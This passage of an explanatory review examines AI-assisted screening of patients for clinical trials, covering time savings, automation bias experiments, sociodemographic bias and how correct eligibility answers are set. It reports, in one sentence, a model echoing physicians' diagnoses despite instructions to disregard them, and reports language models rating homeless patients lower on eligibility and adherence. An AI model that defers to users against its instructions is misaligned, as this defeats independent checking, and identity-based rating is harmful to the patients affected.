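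The enrollment comparison cannot prove this, because the numbers are small. They are compatible with the AI group's candidates being a third less likely to enroll than the manual group's, or nearly twice as likely. Enrollment is also a weak test of eligibility, because more than nine in ten candidates in both groups never joined, many of them perhaps for reasons unrelated to the criteria. If 46 of the AI group's 458 candidates had been ineligible, three or four fewer would have enrolled, and chance alone can easily move a count of 35 by six in either direction. Enrollment figures also contain no information about eligible patients whom RECTIFIER rejected.

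An expert checked the decisions in the earlier comparison, but Mass General Brigham's announcement, HealthDay's summary and the registry entry describe no such check in the randomized trial. The published accounts therefore provide evidence about how many patients a team can screen, but readers can only infer whether its decisions were correct.

Even if AI only made screening faster, some of that gain would count as accuracy for the site as a whole, because eligible patients whose charts nobody opens are wrongly excluded too. If staff recognize 90% of the eligible patients whose charts they review but reach only 62% of the charts, they will find about 56% of all eligible patients. Recognizing every eligible patient in those charts would raise that to 62%, while reviewing every chart with their current skill would raise it to 90%. How much this matters depends on whether staff would have reached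 the remaining charts later. Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to complete enrollment, which assumes that slow screening is what delays enrollment.

Unlu and both senior authors, Samuel Aronson and Alexander Blood, reported that they had recently acquired equity in a related company, AIwithCare. The Accelerator for Clinical Transformation, a Mass General Brigham group in which Aronson and Blood hold senior posts, funded the trial. The enrollment comparison is fairly well protected from bias because assignment was random and the navigators did not know which method was used. The count of patients judged eligible is less protected because the staff who judged eligibility presumably knew which method they were using.

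### The National Cancer Institute experiment

Fang and colleagues measured both agreement with a reference standard and minutes per patient, rather than calendar time. Alongside the tumor board study in Illinois, they tested TrialGPT 2.0 on 100 de-identified referral notes from cancer patients at the NCI. Two clinicians judged each patient against the same nine trials, so each clinician made 900 decisions. One clinician had the AI's output for the first 50 patients and worked without it on the other 50, and the second clinician did the reverse. Every patient therefore had one assisted and one unassisted reading, and a difference in speed between the clinicians could not favor either condition.

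For each trial the clinicians chose between eligible, ineligible for now, and definitely ineligible. "Ineligible for now" covered cases in which new information or a change in the patient's condition could alter the answer. The researchers counted a severe reversal whenever someone rated a definitely ineligible patient eligible, or an eligible patient definitely ineligible. The published figures also allow a count of the milder disagreements:

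| | Clinician with AI | Clinician alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean decision time per patient | 58.4 s | 129.8 s | |
| Agreement with the reference standard | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Severe reversals | 5 | 16 | 11 |
| – ineligible patient rated eligible | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| – eligible patient rated ineligible | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Milder disagreements (approximate) | 49 | 36 | 88 |

Decision time fell by 55.0%. It fell in both halves of the experiment, from 100.9 to 41.2 seconds in one and from 158.8 to 75.5 in the other, so whichever clinician had the AI's help was the faster one. Agreement with the reference standard barely moved. The difference of 0.2 points amounts to about two decisions in 900, and it favored the clinicians working alone. (The reference standard drew partly on the clinicians' own answers, which probably raised both scores.)

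This result is close to what the case for speed predicts, and it is also reassuring about the clinicians' judgment. The AI alone disagreed with the reference standard on 99 decisions, and the assisted clinicians on only 54, so the clinicians cannot have simply copied the AI. They avoided many of its errors while working in less than half the time. But they were no more accurate than they would have been alone, so the pair did not achieve complementarity on the overall score.

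The severe reversals support the rival view, that AI assistance reduces errors. There were 5 with AI assistance and 16 without it. If the AI had made no difference and the 21 errors were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. But the errors may well not be independent, since a clinician who misunderstands a criterion can repeat the mistake across several patients. Fang and colleagues write only that assistance "may reduce" such reversals.

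The improvement was also confined to one kind of error. Severe false inclusions fell from 14 to 1, while severe false exclusions went from 2 to 4. The false exclusion counts are too small to show that AI made those errors more common, but they do not show a benefit. How a site judges the result should depend on how it weighs the two errors. If a severe false exclusion is more than 6.5 times as bad as a severe false inclusion, the unassisted clinicians did better. A site could reasonably weigh them that way, since false exclusions usually go unnoticed.

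Assisted clinicians made more mild errors than unassisted ones, which is why the two groups' averages were similar. The AI's lists of missing information may have made assisted clinicians more willing to choose "ineligible for now". If so, the AI replaced some confident mistakes with cautious ones. A cautious mistake means that an ineligible patient has to be reviewed again, and it can cause a delay for an eligible patient.

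### What the clinicians' timing left out

The clinicians recorded the time they took to decide on each trial, which averaged about 14 seconds without AI and 6.5 seconds with it. They did not record the time they spent reading the patient's notes, and the figures also exclude the time the software took to produce its report. The software's running time matters little, because it can run before the clinician starts, and it averaged only 21.7 seconds in a separate test on 25 cases.

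Leaving reading time out of the measurements matters more. The AI saved 71 seconds per patient, or 55% of the measured time. The notes averaged 325 words. If a clinician needed two minutes to read them with or without AI, the total would fall from about 250 seconds to 178, a saving of 29%. For a hospital record that takes half an hour to read, the same 71 seconds would be less than 4% of the total. AI might also shorten the reading, but this experiment could not detect that.

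The NCI experiment and the Pennsylvania and Emory trial may have produced different results on time partly because they timed different tasks. The NCI clinicians worked from short referral summaries that somebody had already condensed from the record, so the experiment timed only the last step. The Pennsylvania and Emory coordinators had to find the facts in whole charts. Fang and colleagues' abstract mentions the 55.0% reduction together with 288 cases from several centers, but the researchers timed only the 100 cases at the NCI.

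In a survey, clinical reviewers who used TrialGPT 2.0 rated it 4.92 out of 5 for the safety of its content and 4.54 for usability, but 3.85 for perceived efficiency. *The Daily Dose* (2026) also reports mixed results on time savings at a radiation oncology service that used a language model to summarize records and suggest trials. Users' estimates of the time they saved add up to about 560 minutes a day, but the estimates varied widely between users and did not always correspond to less time spent on chart review.

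An earlier experiment with the first version of TrialGPT produced about the same time saving. In *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, two doctors assessed six partly invented patients for six cancer trials, and each patient–trial pair was read once with the AI and once without it. The doctors did a quick triage, deciding whether to reject each patient or keep them for further investigation. They took 42.6% less time with the AI, with slightly larger savings on long case descriptions than on short ones.

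Their accuracy was 97.2% with the AI and 91.7% without it, or 35 versus 33 correct answers on 36 pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger NCI experiment, which used a newer version of the system and 900 pairs, also found a time saving but did not reproduce the gain in average accuracy.

The system's developers ran both experiments outside a working trial, which is typical of the field. Wójcik and colleagues rate patient–trial matching as one of the best-supported uses of AI in trial operations, but they grade the evidence only "moderate" because most of it comes from old records or simulated screening.

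### Whether saved minutes become screened patients

The most detailed study of what staff do with the time they save predates language models. *A Real-Time Automated Patient Screening System for Clinical Trials Eligibility* (Ni, Bermudez and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called ACTES, installed in the emergency department of Cincinnati Children's Hospital. ACTES compared coded data and the text of clinical notes with the criteria of six trials, and gave coordinators a ranked list of patients, updated every ten minutes. The coordinators checked the listed patients' records before approaching anyone.

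An observer shadowed the coordinators for 96 two-hour sessions, half of them with ACTES, and noted every 30 seconds what they were doing. Reading records on screen took 38.5% of their time without the system and 25.6% with it, or about 46 and 31 minutes per session. At that pace they could have screened about 50% more patients in the same time. They spent much of the time saved on other work. Administrative tasks for the studies rose from 10.9% to 15.8% of their time, and work-related conversations from 6.6% to 10.5%.

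The number of patients screened rose by much less than the time saving would have allowed. The average per trial each week went from 25.8 to 29.6, a 14.7% increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Average weekly enrollment went from 2.7 to 3.0 patients per trial, but it rose from 1.5 to 2.4 in one trial and fell from 5.2 to 4.2 in another. These figures compare the year with ACTES to the year before, so a change in the number or type of patients arriving could explain some of the difference.

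Coordinators could not control when doctors filed their notes, which was sometimes late. ACTES could then recommend a patient hours after the relevant diagnosis. The average visit lasted 3.4 hours, so by then the coordinator could no longer approach the family. Reading records faster does not shorten the time to determination if the relevant facts have not yet been entered.

In an earlier study, members of the same group counted charts instead of minutes. Ni, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching*, used past records of 215 children with cancer and 55 trials to calculate how many patients an oncologist would have to review to find everyone who had actually joined a given trial. The average was 163 when only age, sex and enrollment dates narrowed the list, and 24 with the software's ranking, a reduction of 85%. The reduction in practice would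 be smaller, because the count stops at the last patient who enrolled, and an oncologist working through a live list couldn't recognize that point and would have to read further to be sure.

The most widely publicized claim about enrollment concerns IBM's Watson. Mayo Clinic began using the system in July 2016 and later announced an 80% increase in enrollment in its breast cancer trials. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic sees 80% increase in breast cancer clinical trial enrollment* describes a before-and-after comparison at one practice, with staff validating the matches. Mayo Clinic itself wrote that use of the system "has been associated with" higher enrollment. New trials, extra staff attention or a change in the patients could also have contributed, and without a parallel group, their effects can't be separated from the software's.

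In a later study using different data, *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*, Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues (2021) used Watson to screen past records of 318 Mayo breast cancer patients for four trials. Working alone, Watson agreed with manual screening on 87.6% of decisions. It agreed on 90.6% in a separate group of patients whose missing or conflicting facts staff had resolved. Because the two groups contained different patients, the three-point gap is weak evidence that the staff's work improved accuracy. The team, which included IBM employees, left open whether faster screening leads to more enrollment.

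Claims of higher throughput have returned with newer systems. Dyania Health, whose model had been compared with the two nurses on melanoma records, also supplied software for a trial in polycythemia vera, a blood cancer. The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens, Improves Enrollment* reports that the software reduced screening time and that more patients entered the trial than with standard methods. The oncologist Aaron Gerds recalled getting a list of about 30 eligible patients within seconds.

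According to Cleveland Clinic's *AI Screening Platform Accelerates Trial Recruitment in Polycythemia Vera*, the software found seven times as many eligible patients as the usual workflow, with a positive predictive value of 100% after staff had verified its results. The sevenfold increase is a large gain in throughput. The 100% is weak evidence of the software's accuracy, because staff who verify a list remove the patients they consider ineligible, leaving only those they judge eligible.

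## The case that AI assistance introduces errors of its own

A coordinator who screens a patient's chart without AI looks through it for the answer to each criterion. If an AI verdict is already on the screen, she has to decide whether it is wrong. Critics of AI-assisted screening worry that she may then search less, and mostly on the pages the software points to. As a result, she may accept some of the AI's errors, including ones she would not have made alone.

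If the critics are right, the coordinator's review, which is the main safeguard in AI-assisted screening, is weaker than it looks. The site's records would show that the AI and the coordinator agreed, even when only the AI had really searched the chart.

AI assistance would also make errors more alike. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people who correct a machine's suggestions make more systematic errors than people who start from scratch, whose errors are more random. A second coordinator can often catch a colleague's random slip. If both have seen the same wrong verdict, they may both accept it, and their agreement will make it look correct. Software that counts maintenance chemotherapy as a second line of treatment will also do so at every site that uses it, so a trial could lose patients like Ruth at all of them.

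### Following, overlooking and dismissing the AI

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, she fails to act because the system did not prompt her to.

Suppose the AI marks Ruth's liver function as adequate and quotes a normal blood test from March. The June results, further down the same chart, show that her liver enzymes have tripled. Without the AI, the coordinator would have started with the latest results. Instead, she sees the normal value in the quotation and passes Ruth. This is a commission error, and it leads to a false inclusion that formal screening should catch.

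As an example of an omission error, suppose the trial also excludes patients with lung scarring. The AI's summary of Ruth's other illnesses lists high blood pressure and arthritis but leaves out the scarring that a radiologist described, because the search never fetched that page. Everything in the summary is true, so the coordinator finds nothing to correct and never opens the radiologist's report.

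Under-reliance is the opposite failure. The AI finds the May letter that gives Ruth's ECOG score as 1. But the coordinator has already read the older letter that gives it as 2, and the software got two dates wrong last week, so she keeps the 2 and rejects Ruth.

A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues shows how much physicians may lose by relying too little on AI. Fifty physicians worked through short case descriptions with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians. The physicians who used the model therefore missed most of the possible gain. Distrust may explain only part of the gap, since many of them may not have known how to question the model effectively.

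Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces how the concept later spread to studies of clinical software. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the bias is largely a matter of attention. People who trust a system look less at the underlying information, or look at it without taking it in, and this happens to both experts and novices. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2012, including what makes the bias stronger or weaker. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera later examined how hard an output is to check, which they called verification complexity. People are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

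Verification complexity varies greatly between eligibility criteria. A coordinator can confirm that a tumor has a certain mutation from one dated laboratory report, which the AI can quote. But to confirm that a patient has never had an autoimmune disease, she would have to read the whole chart, because no quotation can prove that something is absent from it. Most exclusion criteria require confirming an absence in this way. If Lyell and Coiera are right, she will defer to the AI most on those.

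Long criteria may be a problem for the same reason. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared three language models with human reviewers on 85 patients, and disagreement rose with the number of words in a criterion. A long criterion with several exceptions also takes a person longer to check. This adds to the temptation to accept the AI's answer, even though it may be least reliable on these criteria.

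### Experiments with planted errors

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) studied automation bias by deliberately giving radiology residents advice that was sometimes wrong. Twenty residents read text reports, without images, of 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. Two radiologists had settled the right answers in advance, and each case had one version in which the AI's estimate agreed with them and one in which it was badly wrong. Every resident saw one version of each case and chose between routine screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and biopsy.

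| Share of management decisions that were correct | AI estimate correct | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Early-stage residents (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage residents, malignant cases only | 92.0% | 48.0% |

With wrong estimates, the residents made 25 fewer correct decisions out of 150, and early-stage residents accounted for 24 of the 25. Many residents had noticed a problem. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. Yet in 19.4% of the wrong-estimate cases where they categorized the lesion correctly, they still chose the management that fitted the AI's estimate.

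The advanced residents' resilience is encouraging, but the evidence for it comes from only ten people. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read real mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that accuracy among the very experienced readers was 82.3% when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the inexperienced readers, it was 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience helped in both experiments, but it came close to removing the effect only in the smaller one.

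Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and all had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

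The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a rubric covering their diagnoses, their reasoning and the tests they proposed. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages understate the effect of flawed advice because only three of the six cases contained an error. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, it scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors.

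A third experiment used a lower error rate and a more routine task. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to a summary by Epocrates.

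These experiments show that people often follow wrong advice. They are weaker evidence that the advice makes people worse than they would have been alone, because neither the breast imaging experiment nor Qazi and colleagues' trial had a group working without AI. The accuracy gap between people given right and wrong advice combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. For example, if early-stage residents would have made 60% of their management decisions correctly without any estimate, good advice would have raised that figure by about 17 percentage points and bad advice would have lowered it by about 15. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline, and wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it.

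The researchers also planted far more errors than a useful product would make. Half of the AI's estimates in the breast imaging experiment were wrong. If 5% had been wrong and the early-stage residents had reacted the same way, they would have decided correctly 75.7% of the time, less than two points below their score with advice that was always right. But they might have reacted differently, since someone who has accepted 50 correct estimates in a row could be less alert when reading the 51st than a resident who keeps seeing absurd ones.

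### From diagnosis to chart review

Diagnosing a vignette is like prescreening a chart in that a person reads a verdict with reasons in fluent prose, has access to evidence that could overturn it, and remains responsible for the answer. But a vignette contains every relevant fact in a page or two, so the physicians in these experiments had the contradicting evidence in front of them. In screening, the fact that would overturn an AI's eligibility verdict may be on page 240 of a scanned file, which should make automation bias worse.

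Other differences should make the effect milder. A coordinator can look up a definite answer for many criteria, whereas a diagnosis is often a matter of judgment. She also works with the same software for months and can learn its habits, while most of the clinicians in these experiments saw between six and 18 cases.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied a task much closer to chart review. Their 18 participants, medical students and recent graduates with clinical experience, marked every medical concept in hospital notes and matched it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. Some worked without suggestions. Others saw ten suggested entries for each term they highlighted, and could search the vocabulary if none fitted. A third group also saw suggestions, but the researchers had secretly removed the correct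 entry from some of the lists.

When the software could not have had the answer, for instance because a term was obscure, the third group searched 82% of the time. They were less careful with terms that the software would normally have handled but whose entries the researchers had removed, searching only 73% of the time. They ended up with the right term and entry in 53% of these cases, compared with 76% for the other two groups. Some decided that no entry existed, while others settled for a similar one, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" when the right entry was "echocardiogram".

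This is better evidence of induced error than the diagnostic experiments. People without suggestions searched for the same entries and found far more of them, so the incomplete lists made the third group perform worse than it would have alone. The effect also occurred mostly where people had reason to trust the software. By the same logic, a coordinator who knows that her AI is good at staging would check its staging least.

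In the second part of the experiment, the software filled in many of the annotations before the participants started. They corrected wrong entries, but they accepted some annotations on passages that should not have been marked, and they added fewer of their own. In exit surveys, they said they had been thorough. Such omission errors are hard to manage because people don't notice that their behavior has changed. The software was much weaker than today's language models, which would leave fewer gaps for people to fill, though people might also look for them less.

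Beck and colleagues tested which errors people catch. They recruited 2,784 people online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves:

| Planted error | Share of people who caught it | Closest equivalent in a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number | 82% | A misquoted laboratory value |
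| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% | An outdated ECOG score |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% | Maintenance chemotherapy counted as a second line |

Most people caught errors when they only had to compare two numbers, but most missed errors when they had to understand the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In another table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% accepted it. Poor understanding of the rules therefore led to both automation bias and under-reliance.

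A trained coordinator knows her protocol much better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so she should catch far more than 31% of errors like the one about Ruth's chemotherapy. But she would probably catch fewer than 77% of outdated facts, because the participants had the right year in the same small table, while she has to find a newer letter that the AI did not cite. That would fit the poor results Parikh reported for performance status.

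Two studies from working clinics point to less harm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which some physicians had AI assistance for their consultations. A classifier trained to tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians without AI did little better than chance, which the researchers take as strong evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted the AI's content. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

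In both settings, however, the clinician had a source of information besides the AI. The physicians saw the patient, and a doctor checking a transcript of her own dictation presumably remembers roughly what she said. A coordinator who prescreens Ruth has never met her and has only the chart, possibly as summarized by the AI. The review of voice technology also notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

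### Bias against groups of patients

An AI could also treat patients differently because of who they are. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* (2026) reports the largest test of this. The researchers took 58 protocols of US trials and wrote 15 patient vignettes for each, which physicians checked. They then made 34 versions of every vignette, all with the same medical details. One gave no information about the patient's identity, and the other 33 added a label such as a race, an income level, a sexual orientation, unemployment or homelessness. Nine language models rated the patients' eligibility on a scale from 1 to 5 and also assessed questions such as whether a patient would adhere to the trial's requirements, producing about 5.3 million evaluations in all.

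Most labels changed the average eligibility rating by less than 0.05 points, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change under 0.10 as trivial. Only the homelessness label exceeded 0.10, lowering the average by 0.121. The differences were much larger on questions that the criteria did not settle. Patients labeled homeless scored 0.595 points lower on expected adherence and 0.715 lower on resources.

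In studies of emergency care, AI recommendations also varied with patients' identity. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases and found that the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times more often for patients labeled as belonging to LGBTQIA+ groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* found that OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, was consistent on triage, tests and treatment but not on mental health screening. Hospitals cannot count on new models to solve the problem, because Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that GPT-5 varied its decisions with patients' identity at least as much as the older GPT-4o.

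A coordinator is unlikely to notice a shift in eligibility ratings of this size. An average loss of 0.121 points would result if about one homeless patient in eight lost a full point and the rest lost nothing. Reviewing one of those patients, she would see a rating of 3 with a plausible rationale and could not tell that the same chart with a home address would have received a 4. If she expects homeless patients to miss appointments, the lower rating will also seem right to her. A site could detect the pattern by running the same records twice with the housing label changed, or by comparing pass rates across many patients, but not by checking charts one at a time.

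The size of the risk depends on what the site asks the AI to do. A system that judges one criterion at a time and quotes its evidence mostly answers questions like those on which the models were consistent. A system that ranks patients by how promising they look as participants may also judge their adherence and resources. Some protocols call for similar judgments by requiring that patients be able to comply with the trial's procedures. A site could have a person judge that criterion without an AI rating, although people have prejudices too. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more or less biased than the staff they would assist.

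### Errors prevented and errors induced

Defenders of AI assistance reply that unaided reviewers make systematic errors too. In the RECTIFIER comparison, staff stopped reading as soon as they found one reason to exclude a patient, so misreading a single note could exclude an eligible patient. A coordinator who misunderstands a criterion will misjudge every chart it applies to. Automation bias therefore raises the total number of errors only if it causes more errors than the AI prevents.

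Let *e* be the share of decisions a coordinator would get wrong alone. Let *p* be the share of those errors that the AI's output leads her to correct, and let *i* be the share of her right answers that it leads her to change or miss. Then:

Change in error rate = (1 − *e*) × *i* − *e* × *p*

The first product is the errors induced and the second is the errors prevented. AI assistance reduces errors when the result is negative. Suppose that *p* is 40% and *i* is 3%, and that two coordinators with different skills each make 1,000 decisions:

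| | Errors without AI | Prevented | Induced | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced coordinator (*e* = 10%) | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| Specialist coordinator (*e* = 4%) | 40 | 16 | 29 | 53 |

The same software helps one coordinator and harms the other, because the specialist starts with fewer errors to correct and more right answers that wrong advice could change. In reality, *i* would probably be lower for the specialist. Wrong advice barely reduced the advanced radiology residents' accuracy, though it greatly reduced that of the very experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

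Most trials measure only the net change in errors. In the Pennsylvania and Emory trial, coordinators made 46 fewer errors per 1,000 items with AI. The AI could have prevented 46 errors and induced none, or prevented 150 and induced 104. To separate the two, researchers need each person's answer before and after seeing the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) collected both in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In that study, 43 physicians worked through vignettes alone and then consulted a customized version of GPT-4. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13.

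That is a favorable balance of about eight to one, but it may somewhat overstate the AI's benefit. The physicians got a second look at their own work, which could have improved some answers without any AI. The AI was also strong, averaging 87% alone, while the physicians scored 75% without it.

Staff who follow the AI cannot copy more errors than it makes. On symptomatic heart failure, RECTIFIER made far fewer mistakes than unaided staff, so even staff who copied its every answer would have made fewer errors than they did alone. The critics' argument is much stronger for a system like Mendel's, which was less accurate than unaided coordinators. It is also stronger for any system at a new hospital, where the error rate may have risen without anyone measuring it and staff still trust the figures from the previous hospital.

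The formula counts all errors equally. A site that doesn't want this can apply the same calculation to false inclusions and false exclusions separately. A tool that prevents 40 false inclusions and causes 27 false exclusions reduces the total number of errors, but formal screening would have caught most of those false inclusions, while nobody will discover the false exclusions.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

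The obvious remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues designed their trial to test this. One group of 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with them, and had to decide whether to revise each answer. Another 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis from the start.

Those who judged first had a final score of 82%, and those who saw the AI first had 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 52 clinical studies and similarly found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first.

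This result suggests that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer is not a general cure. A person who has committed to an answer is presumably harder to persuade, whether the AI is right or wrong. When the AI is more accurate than the person, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, that resistance blocks more right answers than wrong ones. Judging first should help where the software is less accurate than its user, as Mendel's was in the Pennsylvania and Emory trial. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial does not show how well judging first protects people from bad advice.

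They also found that the AI could defer to the physician. When it received the physician's answers along with the case, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it worked without them. This happened despite instructions to disregard the physician's input. A site that wants two independent opinions should therefore run the software before giving it the coordinator's view.

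Other remedies have done less than their advocates hoped. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues showed automation bias despite 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced the bias, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Explanations do not reliably help either, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. In the emissions experiment, the people who had expressed the most skepticism about AI a week earlier caught the most errors. They also rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

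Dusunceli Atman and colleagues repeat the common recommendation that clinicians should justify any decision to override the AI. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues gives a reason for caution. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so its overall accuracy did not suffer. In screening, that trade could be a bad one. If a coordinator can accept "not eligible" with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule it, she is more likely to let a false exclusion stand. A site could instead ask her to cite a page of the chart whether she agrees or disagrees, so that both answers take the same effort, although the experiment did not test that design.

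## What counts as a correct eligibility decision

Counting screening errors requires a correct answer for each decision, but experts can disagree about what a chart shows. One patient in the RECTIFIER comparison was an older woman with obesity, breathlessness on exertion, swollen legs and raised pressures in her heart. Her doctor had written that she did not have heart failure, solely because a blood test for it was normal. The study staff followed the doctor's note, while the RECTIFIER software classified her as having heart failure. Unlu and colleagues judged the software correct because the normal range for that test is not firmly established in people with obesity. They therefore counted the staff's answer as an error, but the error would have been RECTIFIER's if the doctor's diagnosis had been the standard.

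### How researchers settle the right answer

The most careful of the common methods is double review, in which two experts judge every patient independently and a third resolves their disagreements, a step called adjudication. This takes a lot of expert time. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, a French study (PANCR-AI), oncologists spent 44.7 hours judging 341 patient-trial pairs, even though they read short tumor board reports rather than whole charts. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence clinical trial matching system*, an Australian lung cancer study, relied on the consensus of two clinicians and acknowledges that larger studies could not do this. Some teams, including Unlu and colleagues, use only one expert.

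Using past enrollment as the standard takes less work. Patients who joined a trial count as eligible, and everyone else counts as ineligible. Morrison and colleagues found that developers who trained their own matching models generally took the right answers from past enrollments, researchers' own matches or other language models. Enrollment is good evidence that a patient was eligible, since she had passed formal screening. Non-enrollment is much weaker evidence that a patient was ineligible, because she may have declined or never been asked.

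The two standards can differ widely, as the French figures show. The published error rates imply that the oncologists judged about 180 of the 341 pairings potentially eligible, but the hospital had enrolled patients in only 32 cases. If past enrollment were the standard, an AI that always agreed with the oncologists would be counted as making at least 148 false inclusions.

If the standard comes from another language model, a mistake that both models make will be scored as correct. For example, both might count Ruth's maintenance chemotherapy as a second line of treatment.

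### How often experts disagree

Researchers often report agreement between reviewers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two reviewers who each reject 90% of patients at random will agree 82% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two reviewers agree on 91% of patients, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. In PANCR-AI, kappa between the oncologists was 0.83. Haddad and colleagues describe agreement between the people who screened breast cancer patients by hand as substantial but not perfect.

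Experts agree less often when the questions are harder. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports that experts answering questions about the long records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, agreed on 83% of answers at the easiest of three levels (kappa 0.69) and 61% at the hardest (kappa 0.57). Of the disagreements that went to adjudication, about three quarters involved equivalent answers or clinically unimportant differences, and 8.4% were clinically significant. But these were not eligibility questions. When a trial criterion has a fixed cutoff, a minor difference, such as an ECOG score of 1 rather than 2, can change the decision.

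The best evidence on screeners comes from a British trial of bladder testing before surgery for urinary incontinence. Hospitals in the trial followed the same screening procedure, but the share of screened women they judged eligible ranged from 22% to 79%. To find out why, Hilton, Buckley and colleagues gave all 11 screeners the same 20 short patient descriptions (*Understanding variations in patient screening and recruitment*, 2016). The screeners were unanimous on only seven. Of their 220 judgments, 34 (15%) differed from the definitive answer, which was the view of both the majority and the people who wrote the protocol. Individual screeners differed from it on between one and seven descriptions.

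Those 34 errors were 20 false exclusions and 14 false inclusions, giving the group a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 79%. The screeners all read the same short descriptions, so nobody had overlooked a page. Many disagreements came from missing information. The trial required supervised pelvic floor training, which some referral letters didn't mention. One screener wrote that they would send such women the trial information anyway, while another excluded them. Either policy is defensible, so these errors are partly departures from an unwritten rule.

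The decision also depends on the role of the person who makes it. In *Improving the pre-screening of eligible patients in order to increase enrollment*, a cancer center's tumor board proposed 9.1% of patients for trials, the trials' principal investigators proposed 12.9%, and a research assistant working alone from the board's reports proposed 29.0%. The assistant picked all but one of the investigators' patients. More than half of the assistant's candidates were false inclusions if the investigators' decisions are the standard, but the investigators also included too many patients if the tumor board's decisions are.

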